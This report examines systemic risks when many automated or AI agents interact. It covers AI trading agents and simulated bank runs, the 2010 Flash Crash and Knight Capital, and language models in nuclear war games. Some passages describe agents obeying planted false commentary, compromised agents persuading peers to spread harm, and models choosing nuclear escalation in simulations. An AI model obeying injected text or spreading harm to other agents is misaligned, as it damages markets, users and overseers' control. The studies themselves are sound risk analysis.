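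Similar behaviour is not harmful in itself. Ross and colleagues also simulated a market for one asset whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. As AI agents replaced traders who bought and sold at random, the price followed the true value more closely. The researchers then gave every agent the same false commentary, which said that the agent's information overstated the asset's value by 25–30% and told it to trade on the lower figure. When all the traders were AI agents, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times that of the random traders. Because the commentary included a trading instruction, the result partly measures how readily the agents obey planted text.

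Fu and colleagues simulated a bank run with AI agents. Over twelve rounds, fifteen depositors, all using the same model, could leave their money in a bank or withdraw it. They weren't told to cause trouble, and the bank could survive if they stayed. It failed in 77% of the simulations, and with four of the seven models tested, it failed every time. When depositors could form a coalition and bind themselves to stay, the failure rate fell to 26%, and success depended on many of them committing early.

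The same models failed in only 23% of their attempts to crowdfund a project, where backers got a refund if it didn't launch. The agents' incentives evidently mattered as well as their dispositions. Fu and colleagues chose settings in which the bank could either survive or fail, so the 77% figure is not a forecast for real banks.

Deposit insurance should have a similar effect to a refund, because insured depositors get their money back even if the bank fails. *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026) simulated the March 2023 bank runs with AI depositors, and 81.3% of uninsured depositors withdrew, compared with 34.5% of insured ones. The panic also spread to a second bank with different finances, which failed after 40% of its depositors left. A well-capitalised regional bank lost 6% of its depositors and survived.

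Other experiments, however, suggest that AI agents herd less than people do. Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated a classic study of herding, in which each trader has some private information and can also see what earlier traders did. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) reports that the AI agents followed their own information 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for human finance professionals. The agents were less independent when told to maximise profit, and began to follow the crowd when doing so was profitable.

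These findings are compatible with those of Ross and colleagues because herding means copying others, and agents that never copy anyone can still act alike if they read the same news and interpret it in the same way. Hansen and Lee gave their agents separate private information, which agents reading the same news feed wouldn't have. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of AI trading agents, also cites evidence that models copy analysts' ratings when they see them. It reports that no one has tested which tendency dominates in live markets.

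### Cascades that feed themselves

A run is an extreme case of a cascade. Suppose an agent sells, and its sale leads n other agents to sell on average. Each of those triggers n more, so the total number of sales from one initial shock is

1 + n + n² + n³ + … = 1/(1−n)

as long as n is below 1. The average cascade has two sales when n is 0.5, ten when n is 0.9 and 100 when n is 0.99. Near 1, a slight strengthening of the agents' reactions makes a great difference. Going from 0.98 to 0.99 doubles the average cascade from 50 sales to 100.

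Most cascades are far smaller than the average because a few very large ones raise it. In the usual version of the model, 37% of shocks trigger nothing even when n is 0.99. A firm that saw a dozen shocks fade could easily conclude that the next one would too.

If n is above 1, the cascade may never die out, according to *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* (2013). In reality, it would end when sellers had nothing left to sell or somebody closed the market.

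The total depends only on n, so faster agents don't produce larger cascades unless they also react more strongly. Speed determines whether anyone can step in. When n is 0.99, half of the expected sales come in the first 69 rounds of reaction. People have almost three days to stop the other half if each round takes an hour, but only a little over a minute if each takes a second.

In *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets* (2012), Filimonov and Sornette estimated n from US trading data and found that it rose between 1998 and 2010. Growth in trading volume did not explain the rise, and they named trading algorithms as the main source of the short-term reactions that n measures. *Critical reflexivity in financial markets* (2013) re-examined the claim. *Hawkes processes in finance* (2015), a review of the field, reports that later work on a leading US stock-index future found that n had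 stayed very close to 1 throughout, rather than rising.

That would put the market permanently on the edge of an endless cascade, which is one reason to doubt the figure. In *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process*, Hardiman and Bouchaud (2014) note that the figure holds only if the model describes markets exactly, and they think real markets are probably more complicated. Calibration problems can also make n look closer to 1 than it is.

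All these measurements predate trading by language-model agents. Standard measures of herding would work on such agents, but no study covered by *AI Agent Observability in Finance* had applied them to the agents' live trading. Nobody yet knows whether AI agents raise or lower n.

### Shared models and networks of agents

Nagaraj and Lee, who work in the US Federal Reserve system, examine what happens when many agents depend on the same model. In one of their examples, the shared model has a 3% chance of a fault that would do one unit of harm to every agent. Each agent also causes an average of 0.15 units of harm through its own unrelated mistakes, so the average total is 0.18 units per agent.

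In the worst 5% of cases, the shared fault occurs three fifths of the time, so average harm is 0.6 + 0.15, or 0.75 units. With a very large number of agents, the unrelated mistakes average out and stay at 0.15 even in these cases, but adding agents does not reduce the 0.6 from the shared fault. Nagaraj and Lee chose these numbers for illustration and did not estimate them from real systems.

Faults can also spread from one agent to another, through shared tools or login credentials. Let β (beta) be the number of further agents that each compromised agent infects on average. Below 1, an outbreak stays small however many agents there are. Above 1, an outbreak that takes hold reaches a share S of them, where

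S = 1 − e^(−βS)

This gives about 31% of all agents when β is 1.2 and 80% when it is 2.

When agents can talk to one another, a compromised agent can also persuade others to do something harmful without breaking into them. Suppose each compromised agent infects an average of 0.8 others by technical means and persuades 0.4 more. If the persuaded agents also spread the harm by both routes, the total is 1.2, and because this is above 1, the harm can keep growing. A security team that checked only the technical route would find 0.8 and expect the spread to die out.

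In the July attack on Hugging Face, 58% of the agents in contact with one another joined, which is the share the formula gives when β is 1.5. One case can't confirm the formula, because almost any share would fit some value of β.

Using different models would protect agents against a fault in any one model, but Nagaraj and Lee show that this might not be enough if the agents also respond to one another. Suppose each agent's harmful activity increases by a fraction λ (lambda) of its peers' average. Total harm is then multiplied by 1/(1−λ). If agents defer to one another more under stress, so that λ rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the multiplier rises from 1.25 to 5 for all of them at once, even if no two use the same model. It is a conjecture that AI agents defer more to one another under stress, and Nagaraj and Lee say that experiments could settle it.

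### Automated buying on the power grid

Agents also respond to shared signals outside finance. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) works through an example of a smart grid in which AI agents buy and sell electricity for homes, power plants and trading firms. A favourable forecast for renewable energy leads to a surge of optimistic news. Trading agents that measure how positive the news is buy electricity contracts, which pushes up the price. Other agents, designed to follow trends, then buy as well. Industry news sites report the rising price, the news becomes more positive, and the first agents buy again. Eventually some traders take their profits or an outside shock breaks the trend, and the price collapses, much as US share prices briefly did in the crash of May 2010.

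Darius and colleagues constructed this scenario but did not simulate it. Its first step is questionable, because plentiful wind or sunshine normally makes electricity cheaper. The agents would have to react to the tone of the news and ignore what it meant for supply. As evidence that herding occurs in energy markets, Darius and colleagues cite research on oil price swings and on crises such as COVID-19, when market participants increasingly followed one another. They accept that mature trading agents might stop buying once prices made no sense, though even brief imitation could do damage.

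The evidence is better for a simpler problem, in which agents don't copy each other. *Price-Optimized EV and Heat-Pump Scheduling Can Exceed Uncoordinated Feeder Peaks* (2026) simulated a rural power network in which software in each home charged the electric car and ran the heat pump when electricity was cheapest. This saved each home money, but because every home saw the same price, they all drew power in the same few hours. In every winter, spring and autumn week simulated, the resulting peak load on the local network was higher than when cars charged at random or fixed times.

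A grid fee that varied by time of day mostly moved the peak into low-fee hours, and the peak was still at least 90% as high as before. A central controller that spread out the demand removed all the overloads this demand had caused.

Two other papers argue that simulations of this kind exaggerate the danger. *Smart charging without rebound peaks* (2026), on electric cars, and *The overlooked price feedback* (2026), on home batteries, point out that earlier studies held the price fixed. One of those studies predicted a new peak 60% above the historical one once half of drivers had electric cars. But if millions of cars start charging at 2 a.m., the wholesale price then rises, and it will be cheaper for some of them to charge at 3.

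Similar reactions don't always produce a run. A bank withdrawal gives other depositors more reason to withdraw, but a car that starts charging pushes up the electricity price, which gives other cars less reason to charge at that hour, provided that the price changes before they decide. Trend-following agents in the same electricity market would remove this protection, because they treat a rising price as a reason to buy.

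To protect a local network, the price also has to reflect the load there. If one village has most of a region's electric cars, charging them can overload the village's transformer without noticeably changing the wholesale price.

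## What crashes in automated markets show

Financial markets are the longest-running test so far of machines that act faster than people can react. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) cites an estimate that algorithms handled 92% of trading volume in US stocks by 2019. Markets also keep unusually good records, so investigators have reconstructed some of their failures almost second by second.

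### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large US companies fell almost 1,000 points in minutes and then rebounded. Regulators traced the trigger to the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. It trades only on an electronic exchange run by CME in Chicago.

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the joint findings of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). They found that prices were already volatile and buyers scarce when a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against a fall in the shares it owned. The company set the program to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

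At first there were enough buyers. Some were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade many times a second and seldom hold anything for long. Others bought E-minis and sold the matching shares, which carried the selling pressure into the stock market.

*Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy* (2010) gave Congress CME's own record of the worst seconds of the crash. That record involves stop orders, instructions to sell automatically once the price drops to a set level.

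| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund's program starts selling |
| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency traders buy and sell 140,000 contracts, a third of all trading |
| 2:45:27 | The E-mini trades just below 1,070 points, down from about 1,142 at 2:00 |
| 2:45:28 | Several sellers push the price to 1,062. This triggers a stop order, which triggers another, and the price reaches 1,056. CME's software pauses trading |
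| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes at 1,056.75 |
| About 2:48 | The E-mini reaches 1,097 |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back to its level before the drop, and most shares have recovered |

When the pause began, the waiting buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the number at the start of the day. The fund's program still had 40,000 to sell. For five seconds nobody could trade, but traders could place and cancel orders, so buyers had time to come back. The program then sold the rest as the market rose. The order's size alone therefore can't explain the crash, since its second half did no visible harm.

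Duffy, then CME's chairman, credited the pause with the recovery. He had an interest in doing so, and by his own account several firms had started buying again just as the pause began. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an official advisory committee also thought the pause had worked well, but warned that five seconds might be too short if major news broke. The market was still fragile afterwards. FIA's *Special report CFTC and SEC hold first meeting joint advisory committee* notes that the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but the number of orders waiting near the market price stayed much lower than before.

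### The dispute over causes

Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade that day and on the three days before, from more than 15,000 accounts. The 16 busiest high-frequency accounts together never held more than about 4,000 contracts. With the slower firms that also buy and sell all day, the total was at most 6,000. The fund's order was less than 5% of the 1.6 million contracts traded between 2:00 and 3:00, but more than twelve times what these firms were willing to hold. The trading volume overstated how much selling the market could absorb, because one contract can change hands many times in a minute.

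The high-frequency traders bought and sold in the same statistical pattern during the crash as on the previous days. Just before the pause, they quickly sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price fell further. Such firms routinely sell a position soon after buying it, which does little harm when others are buying. Testing each firm's program for faults would not have revealed the danger, because the crash could happen without any program malfunctioning.

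Themis Trading, a brokerage critical of high-frequency trading, argued instead that the problem was fast firms rapidly reselling contracts to one another. The fund's program set its pace by trading volume, so this reselling made it sell faster.

The strength of this loop depends on how often each contract changes hands. If each contract the program sells changes hands m times, counting the program's own sale, volume rises by m and the program sells another 0.09m contracts. If m is 5, each sale leads to 0.45 further sales, and by the cascade formula the program sells about 1.8 times as much in the same period as it would without the loop. Sales would grow without limit only if m exceeded about 11. The program's total was fixed at 75,000 contracts, so the loop could not add to its sales, but it could bring them forward, which was harmful in a market that was running out of buyers.

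This supports Themis Trading's point about the program's design more than its accusation against the fast firms. Everyone was trading more in those four minutes, and the fast firms' share, about 33%, was close to the 34% that Kirilenko and colleagues found for the previous three days.

Others blamed the seller or market manipulation. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports that Waddell & Reed, widely named as the seller, said it was one of perhaps 250 investors trading the contract and had not meant to disrupt the market. Another theory was "quote stuffing", in which traders place and cancel huge numbers of orders to overload an exchange. *Quote stuffing not to blame for flash crash, Berman insists* reports that Gregg Berman, who led the SEC's investigation, rejected this theory. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house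 in London, with manipulating the E-mini, partly by placing large sell orders he never intended to execute. He later pleaded guilty to spoofing, the legal name for this practice, but how much he contributed to the crash is still disputed.

Researchers even disagree about what the fund's program did. The data firm Nanex argued that the program always waited for buyers, while the economists Menkveld and Yueshen found that half its orders were for immediate sale (both cited in Kirilenko and colleagues).

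### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US shares, failed in a simpler way. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because it made a mistake when installing software. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the mistake in detail.

One of Knight's programs split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter stopped Power Peg once a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked without it. In 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused Power Peg's on-switch for it. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked the eighth.

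When the market opened at 9:30, customers' orders on the eighth server switched on Power Peg, which kept trading because it received no signal to stop. Knight made over 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold another $3.15 billion it hadn't meant to sell.

Knight had a chance to catch the fault before the market opened. Starting at 8:01, its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't set these up as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Once the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building but couldn't quickly tell where it came from, because the account that held it also collected trades from other sources. The account had a $2 million limit, but no system enforced it automatically. The monitoring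 screen didn't display account limits, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty program from the market. Disconnecting it would have stopped the orders without any diagnosis, but technicians searched for the cause while the orders kept going out, and the eventual loss averaged about $10 million a minute. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and Power Peg started up on those too. This repair did harm because staff had misunderstood the fault, so fresher figures wouldn't have helped as they might in the delay models, where corrections do harm because they rely on old figures.

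An SEC rule already required brokers to have controls against such errors. Knight's compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls in 2011 and decided that they satisfied the rule. The review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked. It didn't cover what would happen if the order-splitting program went wrong. Later that year, test data got into live trading and cost Knight nearly $7.5 million, and Knight fixed little beyond that fault. Knight agreed to pay $12 million over the August losses, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

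Knight bore most of the damage. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading, so some other investors got bad prices and some got good ones. Speed alone did not start a cascade, and the wider market did not crash.

### Crashes too short to notice

In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), Johnson, Zhao and colleagues looked for disturbances that no person could have interrupted. They searched stock prices from 2006 to 2011, recorded to the millisecond, for moves of more than 0.8% within 1.5 seconds in which the price ticked at least ten times in one direction before turning. For comparison, a chess grandmaster takes about 0.65 seconds just to realise that her king is in checkmate. The search found 18,520 of these crashes and spikes, or at least a dozen per trading day across all the stocks.

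The events became far more common at shorter durations, and below about one second their sizes no longer followed the statistical pattern that fits longer ones. Johnson and colleagues concluded that below this threshold people drop out and machines alone set prices. They attribute the change to crowding, because very fast programs must be simple and so have few strategies to choose from. If 1,000 traders share 16 strategies, an average of about 60 use each one, and those 60 buy or sell together. In the model, price swings then grow in proportion to the number of traders, rather than to its square root as they do when there are many strategies. With 100 times as many traders, swings would be 100 times as large instead of ten times.

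Johnson and colleagues also suggested that the events were linked to the 2008 financial crisis. The ten stocks with the most events all belonged to financial institutions, and the researchers compared the events to the tiny cracks that appear in an aircraft's fuselage before it breaks.

The weakest part of the paper is its link between the small crashes and the financial crisis. The crisis could just as well have caused the crashes, since investors had good reason to sell bank shares quickly. Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2017), in *Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes*, found that large single orders were the main cause of at least 60% of the events they studied, and that such orders are more likely during a financial crisis.

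Later data also suggest that crowding among machines is not the main cause. Henrichs and colleagues counted 526 events in 100 heavily traded US stocks in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. A third of the 2021 events happened on 28 January, during a short squeeze, when investors who had bet against certain shares rushed to buy them back. The gap between buying and selling prices had typically widened before an event began, and the largest price jumps came with little trading. Henrichs and colleagues conclude that the main cause is a brief shortage of waiting orders, which people can create as well as machines.

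Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, blame these crashes on US trading rules and the division of the market among many exchanges. The SEC's Berman attributed most of them to human mistakes (FA Magazine, *Sudden Stock Crashes Mostly Show Human Error, SEC's Berman Says*). He also said that high-frequency tactics had neither caused nor amplified the ones the SEC examined (Carrier Management, 2013).

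All this concerns what starts the events. Once one starts, nobody can step in, even if a person triggered it with a clumsy order. But there is no good evidence that thousands of these events together endanger the financial system.

### Lower costs and quick recoveries

Automation has usually made trading cheaper. The economists Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011) studied the New York Stock Exchange's switch to automatic price updates in 2003. The exchange introduced the updates for some stocks before others, which let the economists separate their effect from that of other changes. Algorithmic trading increased, and the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed for large companies' shares. Investors pay that gap on every trade, so a small reduction saves them a lot over a year.

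Fast traders may also help markets recover quickly from crashes. In the simulated market of *Rock around the Clock* (2014), they fill waiting orders and leave wide gaps between buying and selling prices, which makes a crash more likely. After a crash, the large price movements draw in more fast traders. They also cancel unfilled orders quickly, so the wide gaps don't last. This quick cancellation makes crashes more frequent but shorter.

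Prices recover less completely than the Flash Crash suggests. Braun and colleagues found that a quarter of very short price moves had almost reversed after one trade, but fewer than 40% had reversed completely within 100 trades. In a busy stock, 100 trades may take only seconds, so these figures don't include slower recoveries.

These programs all followed fairly narrow rules. An agent built on a language model could easily have read Knight's 97 emails before the market opened, and it might have interpreted them correctly. But it could also be misled by a false news story, which can't mislead a program that only counts shares. Researchers have tested such agents mostly in simulated markets, as Ross and colleagues did with their false commentary.

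### How far the comparison goes

The best lesson for other systems is to stop first and investigate afterwards. CME's software paused the E-mini without any information about who was selling or why. According to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, the regulators released their findings on 30 September 2010, almost five months after the crash. People still argue about the cause. Knight's staff, by contrast, tried to find the cause of their problem before stopping the program.

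Automated activity is easier to stop in a market than almost anywhere else, partly because a market has prices. A price that falls too far is a visible sign of trouble, and anyone who buys at that price can profit when it recovers. If AI agents at an insurance company wrongly reject thousands of claims, no price falls to reveal the mistakes, and outsiders can't make money by correcting them.

Markets also have central records. Kirilenko and colleagues could follow each account because every E-mini trade passed through one exchange. The SEC later acquired a system that collects all share orders posted on the national exchanges, according to Carrier Management. Companies that run AI agents keep separate logs, which is one reason OpenAI and Hugging Face took days to discover that they were investigating the same attack.

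Exchanges can cancel some trades. During the Flash Crash, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40 p.m., and Nasdaq announced that it would cancel trades beyond that threshold, so an investor who sold at half the earlier price was not covered. Cancelling a trade puts both sides roughly back where they started, but a data leak or a missed medical diagnosis can't be reversed this way.

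CME could halt all trading in the E-mini because the contract traded nowhere else. Shares traded on many exchanges, and some fell much further than the E-mini that afternoon. The market-wide circuit breaker didn't operate because the Dow had fallen by just under 10%, and the threshold at that time of day was 20%. Regulators have since changed the halt rules. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in several companies, including Accenture, but orders moved to other exchanges with fewer buyers. CME Group records that an Accenture share sold for one cent at 2:47:54, more than two minutes after the E-mini had begun to recover.

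CME had reason to point this out, and single shares always have fewer buyers than a contract on the entire index. But an economy of AI agents would resemble the stock market more than the E-mini, because many companies would run the agents and no one could halt them all. If one company stopped its agents, customers could move the same work to another company's agents, and the error might move with it.

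## Shorter decision times in military crises

An exchange can pause trading for everyone at once and cancel some trades afterwards. No higher authority can halt both sides in a military crisis, and nobody can undo a missile strike. Delay also harms armed rivals more than it harms traders. A slow trader gets a worse price, but a government still deliberating when an attack arrives may lose the weapons it would have used to respond.

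### The flash war argument

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon, popularised the term "flash war" in *Army of None* (2018), by analogy with the Flash Crash. Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer had made a similar argument in 2017, and James Johnson applied it to nuclear deterrence in *AI and the Bomb* (2023). Put together, the argument has five steps:

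1. Each side fears that the other could strike while its own leaders are still deciding.
2. Machines react faster than people, so each side lets them make more decisions. This leaves the other side less time and gives it a reason to do the same.
3. The rivals keep their systems secret, so neither can test how its own will interact with the other's.
4. A mistake or a small clash can therefore set off a series of automatic responses that escalates before leaders understand the first move.
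5. No outside authority can stop it.

Altmann and Sauer imagined two groups of armed drones patrolling close together, one of which mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket and fires. A 2025 essay from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes a similar scenario with cyber agents instead of armed drones. One state's offensive agents learn that bolder attacks get them further into a network, while the other state's defensive agents learn that hitting back protects their state better than blocking attacks. As each agent pursues the goal it was given, the two states drift into exchanging damaging cyberattacks.

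The fourth step is the most doubtful, because machines can escalate only as far as their weapons and orders allow. An air-defence battery can shoot down a drone but can't invade a country. Armies take days to move, so a flash war on land would soon reach a point where people had to make a decision, but missiles and cyberattacks would leave them much less time to make it.

Frightened leaders could also escalate a crisis themselves after an AI system starts it. In September 2026, a group of US and Chinese security experts warned that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, Washington or Beijing might have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

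### Whether leaders would delegate

In 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling described how each side may attack because it fears the other will, much as depositors in a bank run withdraw their money because they expect others to. A simple calculation shows when this fear would lead a government to automate.

Suppose that in a crisis there is a 2% chance that the enemy attacks before people can respond, and being caught unprepared causes 100 units of damage. Relying on people then leads to 2 units of damage on average. An automated system would prevent that damage, but it has a 1% chance of attacking by mistake, which would cause 250 units of damage, or 2.5 on average. The government should therefore keep people in charge. But if the enemy automates, its system might also attack by mistake, which raises the chance of a sudden attack to 3%. Relying on people now leads to 3 units of damage on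 average, more than the 2.5 from automating, so the government should automate too.

With these numbers, a government has no reason to automate if it is confident that its enemy hasn't. If it suspects that its enemy has, it has a reason to do the same, and both sides end up with machines that could start a war by mistake. Trustworthy information about the other side is therefore valuable, which it wouldn't be if each side gained from automating whatever the other did.

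Governments will probably delegate decisions when delay is dangerous and a mistake would do limited harm. In 1987 two Iraqi missiles hit the frigate USS *Stark* and killed 37 sailors. The crew had not switched the ship's automatic gun to the mode in which it could fire by itself. For a ship under missile attack, slowness can be fatal and a mistake usually does limited harm, so navies have good reason to automate. A mistaken nuclear launch would be catastrophic, and a country with submarines that can survive a first strike loses less by waiting because it can still strike back. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green argued in 2019 that states are more likely to adopt risky automation when they fear losing that ability.

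A state might also automate nuclear retaliation deliberately, to make its threats more credible. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites an experimental study suggesting that automation may have this effect because it reduces human control. The Soviet Union came close to automating retaliation with Perimeter, a system for ordering a retaliatory strike if an attack killed the leadership. According to David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), Soviet designers considered a fully automatic version, but the one that entered service left the final step to officers in a bunker.

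### False alarms and the Patriot shootdowns

On 9 November 1979, screens at North American air defence headquarters showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system. Fighters took off, but within minutes officers had checked directly with the radar and satellite stations, which had detected no missiles, and concluded that the alarm was false.

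On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported five American missile launches. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he didn't trust the new system. Sunlight reflected off clouds had triggered the warning. Petrov had no power to launch missiles, and officers above him might also have doubted the report, so it is an exaggeration to say he alone prevented a war.

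A leader who doubts an alarm is usually right when real attacks are much rarer than false alarms. If a warning system produces one false alarm a year and a real attack comes once in 500 years, only one alarm in 501 is real. Even if a crisis raises the chance of an attack that year to one in ten, ten alarms in eleven are false. But the leader has to weigh these odds against the consequences of ignoring a real alarm.

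The officers in 1979 had a second source of evidence, and Petrov had a reason for doubt that the software did not take into account. They also had some time, because a missile takes about half an hour to fly between the two countries. A language model might have reasoned as Petrov did, so these cases don't show that people are always better judges. Payne adds that the historical record contains only crises that ended without nuclear use, so it may make human restraint look more reliable than it is.

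Human supervision did not prevent Patriot air-defence batteries from shooting down two friendly aircraft and killing three airmen during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In March, the software at one battery classified a British Tornado as an anti-radar missile. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired. In April, another battery's screen showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. In Scharre's account, the commander ordered the crew to ready the launchers but did not intend to fire. The launchers were set to fire automatically, and the battery shot down a US Navy jet.

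The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the batteries worked largely automatically and that the army had trained crews to trust the software. This would have suited the heavy missile attack the designers had in mind. In this war, however, coalition aircraft flew tens of thousands of missions while the batteries engaged only nine Iraqi missiles, so an unclear signal was far more likely to be a friendly aircraft than it would have been in such an attack. Crews could intervene, but they had little time and almost no information beyond what the software provided.

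### Language models in war games

Researchers have begun to test how language models would advise or act in a crisis. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios. It varied the country and the wording and asked each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the options ranged from no escalation to using nuclear weapons. Every model chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers, but nuclear threats were much more common. Threats and use together ranged from 8% of ERNIE's answers to 23% of GLM's. A model's five answers to the same question all agreed only 43% of the time, and in 24% of cases the model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

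Payne found far more nuclear use in longer games. Three models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games with 329 turns in total. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. No model made a concession, and in 95% of games at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for battlefield targets. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini 3 Flash chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of escalation, and a random "accident" built into the game raised it to the maximum.

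Part of the gap between the two studies arises because risk accumulates over repeated decisions. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 decisions across both sides. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, 47% of games would include it. A model that seems safe in a single answer can therefore be dangerous over a long crisis. But reaching 95% would require a chance of about 9% per decision, so the rest of the gap must come from differences between the models or the tests.

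In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one, and its win rate rose from zero to 75%. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) found a similar pattern in 320 games between models. War broke out in 65% of ordinary games and in every game whose end date the players knew, but in only 42.5% of games in which players could communicate.

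However, these deadlines set when a game would end, not how long a model had to think. Game theory would predict aggression in a round that a player knows is the last, because the player has no future cooperation to protect. None of these experiments tested the central claim of the flash war argument, that shorter deliberation causes escalation.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which Rivera and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4. All five escalated at first, with occasional nuclear strikes. Another 2024 study, by Lamparth and colleagues, found that models were more aggressive than human experts in a simulated crisis between the US and China.

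### Why simulated choices may not predict real ones

The rules of Payne's game rewarded escalation. The side that escalated further on a turn gained territory, and a side that gained enough won outright. Real leaders would also have to consider deaths, their allies and their own survival. Jensen and colleagues used a multiple-choice format that left out options such as asking for more information or sending a private message to the enemy.

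Small changes in presentation can also reverse a model's choice. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear power facing an opponent that could not retaliate. Each combination of scenario and language was run 30 times. When the nuclear power was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40% of English runs and no Japanese runs. Telling it to reason only in English raised the English figure to 93%. Touchent presented the decision as a board game because several models refused to answer a direct question about nuclear use. The results therefore partly reflect how models play games, and a model that refused to answer in a real crisis would not have recommended a launch.

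Comparisons with people give further reason for caution. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) lists fifteen studies that compared language models with human players in strategic games, all of which found some measurable difference between the two. In one of them, people also changed their strategy when they played against a model. Leaders who know that a rival relies on AI might behave differently from leaders in past crises.

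For these reasons, the percentages are poor forecasts of war. The instability that Jensen and colleagues found is a more direct reason for concern, because an adviser that changes its recommendation when asked the same question again is unreliable, whatever its average answer.

### Pledges and talks in 2026

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will control decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. The exceptions are Israel and North Korea. The US and China made the commitment jointly in November 2024.

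In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping went a little further (Lonergan, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, 2026). The Chinese account of their meeting affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control". The American account announced a regular dialogue on "super intelligence" and a channel for reporting incidents. Neither measure includes enforcement or verification, and Lonergan regards them as ways to reduce misunderstandings, not as arms control. In mid-November the first talks were still pending, and the two governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

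In Payne's games, only the side that had an accident knew it was one, so its opponent took it for a deliberate attack. A government that could explain an accident within minutes through an incident channel might prevent retaliation, if its rival believed the explanation. A channel that took a day to answer would be too slow for the scenario the US and Chinese experts described.

Broader agreements are doing badly. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February without a successor. It still sees more room for agreement on AI in nuclear decisions than on many other nuclear or AI questions. UN talks on autonomous weapons ended in November with a plan to develop regulations by 2028 but no firm commitment to restrict the weapons,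 partly because Russia opposed one, according to the Associated Press's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

The nuclear pledges cover the decision that leaders were least likely to delegate anyway. They leave out cyber operations and conventional air defence, where the pressure for speed is greater. They also leave out the AI analysis that a leader might rely on when deciding whether to launch.

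### Whether faster analysis gives leaders more time

Faster machines can also give people longer to decide. Suppose missiles arrive 30 minutes after launch, officers need 12 minutes to detect and assess them, and carrying out an order takes five minutes, which leaves the leader 13 minutes to decide. If AI cuts detection and assessment to four minutes, the leader has 21. This argument is convincing as long as the machines only analyse and people still act.

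Automation can also make waiting less dangerous. According to Hoffman, one purpose of Perimeter was to take pressure off a Soviet leader who received an uncertain warning. He could wait to see whether it was real, because retaliation would follow even if he was killed.

Rivals can use the same technology to take that time away, for example by planning attacks faster or finding submarines that were previously safe. Leaders may spend the extra eight minutes trying to understand an assessment that no one can explain to them, or preparing their own strike. If every assessment comes from one AI system, more time will not help them find its errors. The extra time is most useful if officers can check the warning against separate sensors, as they did in 1979.

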